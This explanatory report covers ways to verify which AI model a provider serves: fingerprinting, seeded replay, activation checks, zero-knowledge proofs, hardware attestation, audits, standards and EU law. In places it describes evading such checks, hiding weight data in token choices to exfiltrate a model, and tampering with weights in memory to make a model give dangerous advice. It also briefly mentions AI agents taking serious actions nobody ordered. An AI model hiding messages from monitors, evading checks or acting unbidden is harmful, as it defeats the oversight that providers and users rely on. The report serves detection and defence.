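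The researchers checked eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model the reseller named. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

These mismatches do not establish that the resellers lied about 11 endpoints. In four cases the closest match was a newer or more expensive relative, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to serve. The tool's error rate is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% in a test with known models, and the tool correctly identified all eight models on their developers' own endpoints. But Fang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that it flagged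 5 of 16 genuine models. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight mismatches. Zhang and colleagues write that a match supports but does not prove a model's identity.

The largest loss of quality occurred in a model that passed the fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own endpoint, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. One reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points below the official version on a mathematics competition, yet it passed the fingerprint check and also passed Gao and colleagues' test on the same competition questions. The resellers may have been running the right models with the wrong settings, but the study could not establish the cause. A customer who relies on a model for medical questions should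 therefore test it on medical questions as well as check its identity.

In their survey of resellers, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. They mark two of the seven as close to the threshold, so five failed clearly. Among seven resellers that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, the cheaper version failed more often. The test flagged it at five resellers and the more expensive version at one.

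### Moonshot's checks on hosts of Kimi K2

A developer that publishes its weights has a reason to check the companies that host them, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI found that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts, and released a public test. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) extended the test to a newer version of the model. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends each host the same prompts and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model stopped to call a tool, such as a search engine, and whether it wrote the call correctly.

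Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025 show why the test needs to measure both the number of tool calls and their format. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks made 1,703. Every call from both had the right format, so checking the format alone would have found no difference.

A host can score poorly without having swapped the model. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, got poor scores on the test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* links the problem to the chat template, a file that tells the software how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it, and recommends versions of the model with a corrected template. Moonshot's later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange scores that users reported to wrong settings for choosing the next token, and Moonshot's own service now enforces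 the correct settings.

The later version of the test begins by checking that a host applies these settings. It then measures image reading, tool use, programming and long mathematical answers. Long answers can expose damage from quantisation that short answers hide. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, compared with a few minutes on one processor for API-TAIL, but it shows the host which function is failing. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix mistakes before release, and it plans a public table of results. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so its rankings would be more convincing if somebody independent repeated the test, and they could, because it is public.

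### Evasion and secrecy

These tests can all show that an endpoint's answers differ from a reference, but they can't establish why. A swapped model, a new system prompt and a serving bug like Anthropic's in 2025 could all produce the same test result. A detected difference is a reason to question the provider and run more specific tests, but by itself it is weak grounds for accusing the provider of fraud.

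A dishonest provider can try to recognise the test. The one-letter prompt "x" is easy to spot, and the provider could send it to the approved model or return stored log probabilities while using a substitute for other requests. Zhu and colleagues designed their test around ordinary-looking questions for this reason, and Fang and colleagues can generate new questions whenever they need them. API-TAIL can avoid separate test requests, because it works on ordinary prompts and needs only one response to each. A customer with a copy of the weights could apply it to answers received during normal work, but would have to set the threshold using similar prompts.

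Providers can also make monitoring more expensive without intending to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, but not through its own service. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, this would raise the cost of hourly log-probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. That is still cheap, but the method cannot work if a provider stops returning log probabilities.

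A provider may have a good reason to withhold log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers used them to work out the internal dimensions of commercial models, extract one layer of their weights, and reconstruct prompts from a model's output. Log probabilities can therefore help customers notice a change, but they can also help a competitor copy part of the model or an outsider read a private system prompt. Seeded replay and secure hardware can provide stronger evidence of which model ran, but both need the provider's cooperation.

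## Proving which model ran with the provider's help

Tests that use only a model's answers have to tolerate the normal variation in an honest provider's answers, which gives a dishonest provider some freedom to cheat. A provider that wants customers to be able to check its claims can remove much of that freedom by adding something to its service.

| What the provider adds | What a successful check shows | Whom or what the customer must trust | Main cost |
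|---|---|---|---|
| A shared random seed | The named model would have generated this text, apart from small numerical differences | The checker and its copy of the model | Rerunning a sample of answers |
| A fingerprint of internal activity | The named model processed this text, though something else may have written it | The checker and its copy of the model | Rerunning a sample, plus a little extra data per token |
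| A zero-knowledge proof | Particular secret weights turn this input into this output | The cryptography, and whoever vouches for those weights | Minutes to hours of computing per answer |
| A statement signed by hardware | A genuine chip loaded particular software | The chip maker, the software's reviewers and anyone who can touch the server | Suitable chips and careful configuration |

### Replaying an answer from its seed

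Software that picks tokens at random computes its random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the seed and a copy of the model can repeat the same choices. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used this to build a check called Token-DiFR.

Many serving programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score:

total = score + T × noise

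T is the temperature, and the token with the highest total is chosen. Suppose T is 1 and two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.8. The seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.6, so their totals are 5.1 and 5.4, and the checker expects the second token. A provider that reports the second token gets no penalty. If it reports the first, its penalty is the difference between the totals, 0.3.

To check a whole answer, the checker feeds the prompt and the finished text through its own copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores for every position and is typically three to five times faster than generating the text. The checker calculates a penalty for each token, caps very large penalties, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs on trusted hardware.

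Honest providers also incur some charges, because rounding differs between servers. A rounding error of 0.01 in each score could change the winner only if the totals were almost tied, and the charge would then be at most 0.02. In the example, the totals are 0.3 apart, so the winner would stay the same. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Quantisation disturbs the scores more. Token-DiFR distinguished models quantised to 4 bits from correctly configured ones with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens (roughly 200 words). Smaller changes took more text to detect, because a slightly misconfigured model often still produced more than 95% of the expected tokens. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

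Cheating is also harder with a shared seed than under a statistical test. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantised model's temperature until its text was as predictable, on average, as the original's. A test based on average predictability then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantisation because the seed usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position.

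The method was less reliable when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it then missed a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 and a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. It detected both when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. Giving more weight to rare, large charges also helped.

Running that model on Hugging Face's software produced deviations about as large as those from 8-bit working memory. The researchers decided these deviations were too large to count as harmless noise and left those runs out of their main set of honest runs.

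Token-DiFR could also help providers find their own faults. In 2025, a bug sometimes made Anthropic's servers discard the most probable token. Token-DiFR would probably have given the affected outputs high divergence scores, because a correct copy of the model would have kept that token.

The main obstacle for customers is that the checker needs the weights, so they cannot replay answers from a closed model themselves. The provider also has to accept a seed with each request and disclose exactly how its software picks tokens. At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so customers can already replay answers from open-weight models without a seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model only at that setting. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check.

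### Fingerprints of internal activity

A matching token reveals little about the calculation behind it. A model's activations, the thousands of numbers it calculates internally for each token, reveal much more. In TOPLOC, a method that Ong and others published in 2025, the provider sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the whole list of activations by multiplying it by a random matrix P that the provider and the checker share. The checker replays the text and measures the distance between the two fingerprints:

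d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Here *a* is the provider's list of activations and *â* is the checker's. The compression can reduce 4,096 numbers to eight while roughly preserving the distances between lists. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It does not require a shared seed.

Karvonen and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for using one threshold for all models, which makes it miss quantisation. But when they fitted thresholds to individual models, TOPLOC's fingerprints also detected 4-bit quantisation from a few tokens. Activation-DiFR's clearer advantage is that it needs less data. To detect 8-bit working memory in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of at least 0.9999, it needed 0.375 bytes per token, compared with 0.75 for TOPLOC.

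Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write an answer, or insert an advertisement into a genuine one, and then run the named model over the finished text to get the fingerprints. These would match the checker's, because the checker performs the same calculation on the same text.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would gain little by generating text with a cheaper model and then having the expensive model read it, since the provider would still have to run the expensive model. But if reading a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it, the provider could save money when the substitute is cheap enough. A seeded check would expose the substitution, because the cheaper model would often choose tokens that the seed does not allow.

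### Detecting weights hidden in answers

Replay can also help a developer protect its weights from theft. An intruder who controls a server could smuggle the weights out in ordinary answers. For instance, where two tokens are about equally likely, the server could choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, and the text would still read normally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed replaying a model's answers on a separate, isolated server. With a fixed seed, an unexpected token counts as evidence of tampering, so an intruder can hide messages only in the few positions where rounding could plausibly have changed which token was chosen. In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, this cut the information an intruder could send undetected to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. Stealing a one-terabyte model through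 about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The study reports two different false-alarm rates. Its summary gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. A company that planned its investigations around the lower figure could face a hundred times as many false alarms as it expected.

The method makes a fast theft likely to set off an alarm, but it does not physically stop an intruder from sending data faster, so the developer still needs staff who can respond in time. It also does not cover theft by other routes, or a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The same checks can reveal serving bugs and altered answers, so they are useful even if nobody is trying to steal anything.

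### Zero-knowledge proofs

A replay is possible only if the checker has the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can convince a customer that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved. The process has three steps:

1. **Commitment.** The provider calculates a short value from the weights and publishes it. Like a hash, this value ties the provider to those weights without revealing them.
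2. **Proof.** The provider runs the model and generates a proof that the committed weights turn the customer's input into the output it returned.
3. **Verification.** The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

Verification can be quick because checking a calculation is often easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check whether C is the product of matrices A and B, a computer can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

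A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in full takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 50 million. If C is wrong and the computer draws r from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks that also keep the matrices secret.

Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run through the network) of a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 986 seconds to create the commitment. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 days for proofs and 23 days for commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, and the 23 days seem too high because a provider should be able to commit to its weights once and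 reuse the commitment.

Complete proofs were still slow in 2026. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), they take minutes per query for large language models, too long for most conversations or agents. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into a proof for each layer of the network. Other methods save time by proving or revealing only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a partial check with zkLLM, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends partial proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model.

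| Method | Model | Provider's time | Size of proof | Customer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, complete proof | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, partial check | Llama-2-7B | 0.006 seconds, besides running the model | 3.4 MB | 0.012 seconds |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, partial proof | Llama-2-70B | 13.9 hours, including running the model | About 4.6 MB | 46 seconds |

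The partial check on the smaller model uses a tree of hashes. The provider hashes the values from its calculation, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until a single one remains, and commits to that. It can later reveal any value along with the hashes that connect it to the top of the tree, about 30 for a billion values. The customer checks the values along one path through the network, which is very fast but can miss a change elsewhere. The provider also has to reveal the weights on the path, so repeated checks could gradually expose a closed model.

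In *Seal, Then Sample*, the provider commits to the whole calculation in 163 chunks and then proves five of them. If the provider used the wrong weights throughout, any five chunks would expose it. If it altered only 16 chunks, five chosen at random would include at least one of them about 41% of the time. A single altered chunk would be missed about 97% of the time.

In the 70-billion-parameter test, running the model in whole-number arithmetic took about 97% of the 13.9 hours, far longer than generating the proof. Preparing the model and its commitments took another 5.4 hours, but the provider only has to do this once. These figures come from a single run on a machine with two terabytes of memory.

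A proof about a whole-number version of a model does not cover the faster version that a company normally serves. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) therefore requires a proof to cover the model as it runs in production. It proposes that a provider publish an identifier that commits the provider to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. Anyone with an ordinary computer could then check an answer against the identifier without learning the weights or even the number of layers.

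If xAI had used such a system with an identifier tied to Grok's approved prompt, the altered prompt of May 2025 would not have matched it. An intruder would have had to publish a new identifier, which outsiders could have noticed even if the prompt was secret.

The proposal in *FlashProve-Next* allows some errors, as long as the share of the calculation that exceeds normal rounding differences and the share of tokens that break the rule for choosing them each stay below a public limit. If the token limit were 1%, a provider could alter up to nine tokens in a 1,000-token answer and still pass, and altering one might be enough to remove the word "not".

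Even a complete proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to. Customers still need a signature or an independent tester to link that commitment to the model they approved.

### Statements signed by hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine and its administrators should not be able to read or alter. It can run a model at close to ordinary speed, avoiding the long delays of cryptographic proofs, but the customer has to trust the hardware.

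From startup, the machine computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and a protected part of the chip stores this measurement. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of these measurements. If the customer sends a new random number and the chip includes it in the statement, the provider cannot pass off an old attestation as a current one.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, by ksayid, describes how the user's software checks the attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor. The software traces the chip's certificate back to NVIDIA, checks with NVIDIA that no certificate in the chain has been revoked, and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA expects. The graphics processor accepts work only after these checks succeed. Data then travels encrypted between it and the main processor.

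*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the graphics processor can provide this protection only with a main processor that has similar features, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. These features isolate a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from the server that hosts it, and encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key.

Attestation can also control who gets the weights. A developer can send a hosting company an encrypted model and keep the key on its own server. The server releases the key only after receiving an attestation that matches the approved software. If someone at the hosting company installs an altered version of that software, the measurements no longer match and the model stays encrypted.

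Two consumer services use such hardware to let a user's device verify which software will receive its requests. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that its devices cannot handle. Apple publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect and records the software's measurements in a public log. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested software appears in that log. Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp in 2025. Both companies designed their systems mainly to keep requests private.

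An attestation identifies the model only if the measurements include the weights. If the measured software loads whatever model file it finds, the provider can replace the file without changing the attestation. The same is true of the system prompt. A customer who wants to verify the weights and the system prompt should ask for software that hashes both and adds the hashes to the signed statement.

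The customer also has to trust one company, NVIDIA, to make the graphics chip, issue its certificates and publish the expected measurements. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the components are proprietary and some of their functions undocumented. This makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that the protection works as NVIDIA describes.

### Changing a model in memory

Measurements taken when software loads do not show later changes to it. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a report on altering a model that is already running. Once a server has copied the weights and system prompt into memory, another part of the machine with enough privileges can change them there, while the file on disk still matches its approved hash. The report calls this problem an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI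 model infrastructure* (2026).

Attackers could tamper with AI models through components such as memory controllers, management processors and firmware (the software built into devices). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) gives Eclypsium's example of a small change that leads a model to write insecure code or choose an unsafe software package.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports two other changes that Eclypsium demonstrated. Researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. They also made a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute.

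The attack's conditions are hard to meet, however. Kalaycı (2026) reports in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that an attacker first needs access to either a data-processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic, or the controller that staff use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them.

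Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware, so it benefits from attention to the danger. But two independent hardware experts found the results credible, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. NVIDIA's reply is also consistent with the finding, since the attack works only where the protections are off. A customer therefore needs to know whether the provider has switched them on and whether its attestation includes those settings.

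NVIDIA's security team found a similar weakness in the firmware of a server's management controller. The team used the controller to change the server's start-up settings and switch off Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start.

An attacker may also be able to alter memory without permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers used this method on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card to reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% (The Hacker News, 2025). University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* attributes the damage to a single flipped bit in the exponent of one weight. The exponent sets a number's scale, so flipping its highest bit in a common 16-bit format turns 0.5 into 32,768.

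NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting memory, which can repair isolated flipped bits. In 2026 two other teams used bit flips on NVIDIA cards to take control of the host computer's memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that this works only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory that devices can reach, is off, which is the default in the start-up settings. All these attacks were on cards from before NVIDIA introduced trusted execution on its graphics processors, so they do not show that bit flips could defeat it.

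Physical access to a server is a more direct threat to attestation. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to extract keys that the processor uses to sign attestations. The device cost less than $1,000 to build. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement that a server is running approved software. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. The customer therefore still has to trust whoever controls the building, often the same provider whose claims the attestation was supposed to check.

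## Independent audits, standards and laws

Unlike customers, an independent auditor can enter the provider's building, read its records and question its staff. An audit compares what a company does with a set of written requirements. For AI integrity, most of the requirements concern controls, which are the rules and mechanisms for preventing or detecting unauthorised changes.

### What an auditor examines

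Auditors usually begin with the design of a control. If a company's policy lets engineers approve their own changes, the design is flawed and there is little point in testing whether staff follow it. If the design is sound, the auditor looks for evidence that staff followed it. SOC 2 reports, which cloud companies often show to business customers, come in two types for this reason. A Type I report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over several months.

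The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adapt these methods to companies that develop AI models. They tell auditors to interview staff, obtain a complete list of models and changes, and follow a sample of changes through the records. They also recommend direct tests. For example, an auditor might create a mismatch between a model file and its record to see whether the monitoring system detects it and alerts the right team in time. An auditor might also try to start retraining a model from an account that lacks permission. Such tests provide stronger evidence than a policy document, but the company should run them on an isolated copy.

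The auditor can test the model's behaviour as well, although questioning a model from outside can miss a well-hidden backdoor.

The guidelines leave a lot to the auditor's judgement, and they contain small errors. For example, the advice to model developers on secure file formats instead describes the duties of companies that build services from models.

### Ten changes and their approvals

Suppose a company made 240 changes to its live AI system last year and an auditor has time to trace ten. The auditor should draw them from the deployment log. Every change in the register of approvals has been approved, so a sample drawn from it could not reveal an unapproved one. The Cloud Security Alliance also advises comparing several sources, such as model registries and deployment logs, to make sure the list of changes is complete.

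For each change, the auditor checks that someone other than the requester approved it, that the approval came before the release, and that the test results are for the exact files released.

| Changes in the sample | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Three new sets of weights | All approved before release, with test results for the right hashes |
| Four system prompt edits | Three approved beforehand; one reviewed the next morning, as the company's emergency rule allows |
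| Two safety filter updates | One approved; one with no approval |
| One update to the serving software | Approved, but the test results belong to an earlier version |

Auditors need accurate clocks to establish the order of events. If the approval system's clock runs five minutes slow, a change approved just after release can appear to have been approved before it. Under the guidelines, auditors should therefore check that the company's systems set their clocks from a reliable source.

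One unapproved change in a sample of ten is a poor result, but it gives only a rough estimate of the overall rate. At 95% confidence, the true share could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. Even if all ten had been approved, up to about 26% of the year's changes could have lacked approval. A sample this small can reveal sloppy habits, but it will probably miss a single attack. If an intruder made one of the 240 changes, the auditor had a 4% chance of picking it.

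An auditor can check every machine by comparing hashes. The auditor runs a trusted program on the company's 60 servers to hash the model files, because an insider could have altered the company's own program. The hashes from 57 servers match the current version in the register. Two match a version that the company retired in the spring, so an update never reached those servers. The hash from the last server is not in the register.

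That model could be an engineer's quantised copy or an attacker's replacement. The company should take the server out of service while the auditor finds out who put the file there. The auditor also needs to check that nobody has edited the register, by comparing it with any log values the company has deposited with an outside party.

### When the model changes the next day

If the auditor finishes on 30 June and the company releases new weights on 1 July, the hash comparison no longer covers the model that customers are using. The findings about approvals stay useful for longer, because the same staff are probably still following the same procedures. But the company makes about 20 changes a month, and nobody outside the company has examined the ones made since the audit.

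The Cloud Security Alliance calls for independent audits at least once a year. It also calls for hash comparisons at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. If someone alters a file at a random time, yearly comparisons will take six months on average to reveal the change, while hourly comparisons will take half an hour. Under a separate control, companies should verify a model's signature whenever they load it from storage, which would expose many replacements sooner.

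Continuous reporting to the auditor can fill much of the gap between audits. Each server could hash its model every hour and send the signed result directly to the auditor. The auditor would test this mechanism thoroughly once and then investigate any mismatch. An insider might switch the reports off, so a missing report should set off the same alarm as a wrong hash. The auditor would also need results from regular tests of the model's behaviour.

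Companies can also agree in advance which events require a new audit. The guidelines mention updates, retraining and shifts in how people use a model. Auditing every change would mean 240 audits a year for the company in the example, but auditing only new weights would miss a one-line prompt edit like the one that altered Grok in May 2025. A company could compare hashes automatically after every change and reserve full audits for new weights or new sources of training data.

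*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the leading developers, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

### Who pays, what auditors see and what they publish

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who therefore has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested how much this matters, using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their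 readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund. Payment arrangements currently vary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access to models and computing credits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that paying outside assessors makes their work sustainable and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to report favourable results, but an assessor may still hope for more work from the same developer.

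Auditors and developers also disagree about access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish, but developers worry about leaks and theft.

The dispute affects some parts of an integrity audit more than others. To check whether a company is running the approved model, an auditor needs logs, staff interviews and hashes from a trustworthy program, but not a copy of the weights. The auditor may need to examine the weights and training data to find out whether the approved model was sound, and the developers object most strongly to that access.

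When the EU's AI Act requires an outside body to assess a high-risk system, the assessor gets full access to the training and test data, remotely if appropriate. But it can examine the model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking.

Customers rarely see the full results of an audit. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only under confidentiality terms, and a certificate for an ISO standard lists the activities it covers but not the auditor's findings. Buyers should at least check which activities are covered, because a certificate for a company's cloud service may not cover the systems on which it trains models. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that training systems, data pipelines and deployment systems are all in scope.

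Developers can also influence what outside evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, a condition METR had not accepted for any other report on its website. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidential information and factual accuracy. A company has a legitimate interest in both, but readers can't tell what it removed. A fairer arrangement would let the company redact secrets but require the auditor to publish the overall conclusion and say how much was redacted.

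### The main standards

Auditors need agreed requirements to check AI systems against. Several standards bodies have written such requirements, but the two US projects that would cover security in the most detail are unfinished.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of this adaptation. NIST is also writing overlays, which select security controls from an existing catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. The catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is final.

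The other main texts are the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, and the security baseline EN 304 223 from the European standards body ETSI.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | How far it reaches integrity |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft from December 2025 | Broad goals for recording changes, checking components and keeping backups |
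| NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Outline for discussion from January 2026 | Names relevant controls, mostly without adapting them to AI yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final since December 2023 | Requires a managed process, with few technical details |
| Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines | Released in June 2026; voluntary | Specific audit steps for hashes, signatures and changes |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Final since the turn of 2026; voluntary | Specific duties for developers and operators |

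NIST's draft Profile advises organisations to use version control for any change to an AI system's hardware, software, settings or training data. It explains that approval on paper is not enough because it can be impossible to predict what a change to a model will do without making the change and testing the result. It also recommends keeping protected backups of validated models and clean training data so that organisations can recover from poisoning.

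NIST's draft gives each goal a priority from 1 to 3, with 1 the most urgent. For securing AI systems, it gives a 1 to managing settings and a 2 to recording changes and to checking that hardware and software are authentic before use. These rankings may change, as NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) presents four options for them, including dropping them.

The Profile is also behind schedule. In December 2025, NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026, but in mid-November the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The April plan included another workshop after the next draft, and possibly a second draft, before the final version.

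NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the project formerly called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, and its content has not changed. The new names of the project and the page come from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The overlays have been delayed further. NIST first planned to publish a draft early in the US government's 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to the quarter ending in June. When NIST updated the page in October, the January outline was still the newest document there. The outline (NIST, 2026) covers only predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or forecasts when a machine will break down. It lists, by name only, proposed controls for approving changes, restricting who can make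 them, checking integrity and recording provenance. Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents are due later, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is a finished set of voluntary US practices for incidents in which AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. It advises companies to validate and secure their monitors and to keep evidence. Its definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it doesn't cover hijacked agents, although the same monitors and evidence would help in those cases too. NIST (2026) has also drafted a common vocabulary for attacks on AI agents and is accepting comments until 18 December.

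**ISO/IEC 42001** requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its AI systems and keep improving how it manages them. Its suggested controls include event logs and records of where data came from, but the standard does not prescribe how to hash a model or what an alarm should detect. An accredited body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

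The certificate applies to the management system, so it does not test a model's output or show that a particular model is sound or unaltered. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and bugs degraded Claude's answers later that year. A well-managed company can still make mistakes, so the bugs do not show that the certificate was undeserved.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines go furthest in setting out what an auditor should check. They also cover changes that a provider authorises without telling its customers. An auditor should check whether the provider notifies customers of changes, gets their authorisation for changes that directly affect them, and lets them stay on an earlier version. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 would have been hard to reconcile with the notice requirement.

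ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, began as a technical specification in 2025 and is now a full European Standard. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. Under the standard, developers should publish hashes of the model components they give to others, and log changes to system prompts and other settings. They should treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. Operators should check their logs for signs of poisoning or gradual changes in behaviour. A company that followed this advice would have a record to consult after an incident like Grok's, though a log alone can't prevent an improper change.

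### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires some of these practices, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. Providers and the organisations using the systems generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short to investigate a backdoor that is first triggered a year after it was installed.

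Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Its reference to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities fits an outside hacker better than an employee who misuses legitimate access. Article 17 partly fills that gap by requiring providers to have procedures for managing modifications.

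Article 43 of the EU AI Act covers the assessment that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's approach to medical devices.

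For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might plan to retrain it every month on new applications while keeping its accuracy within set limits. Those updates would not need a new assessment, but replacing the model with one that also judges applicants' video interviews probably would.

Most providers of systems on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses can carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the Act does not guarantee an independent audit. Outside bodies have a larger role in assessing biometric systems and products for which other EU laws already require an outside assessment.

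Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data about how a high-risk system performs after sale, to check whether it still complies. This is the Act's closest equivalent to continuous evidence. The data could reveal a harmful change that no one recorded, if the change affects something the provider measures.

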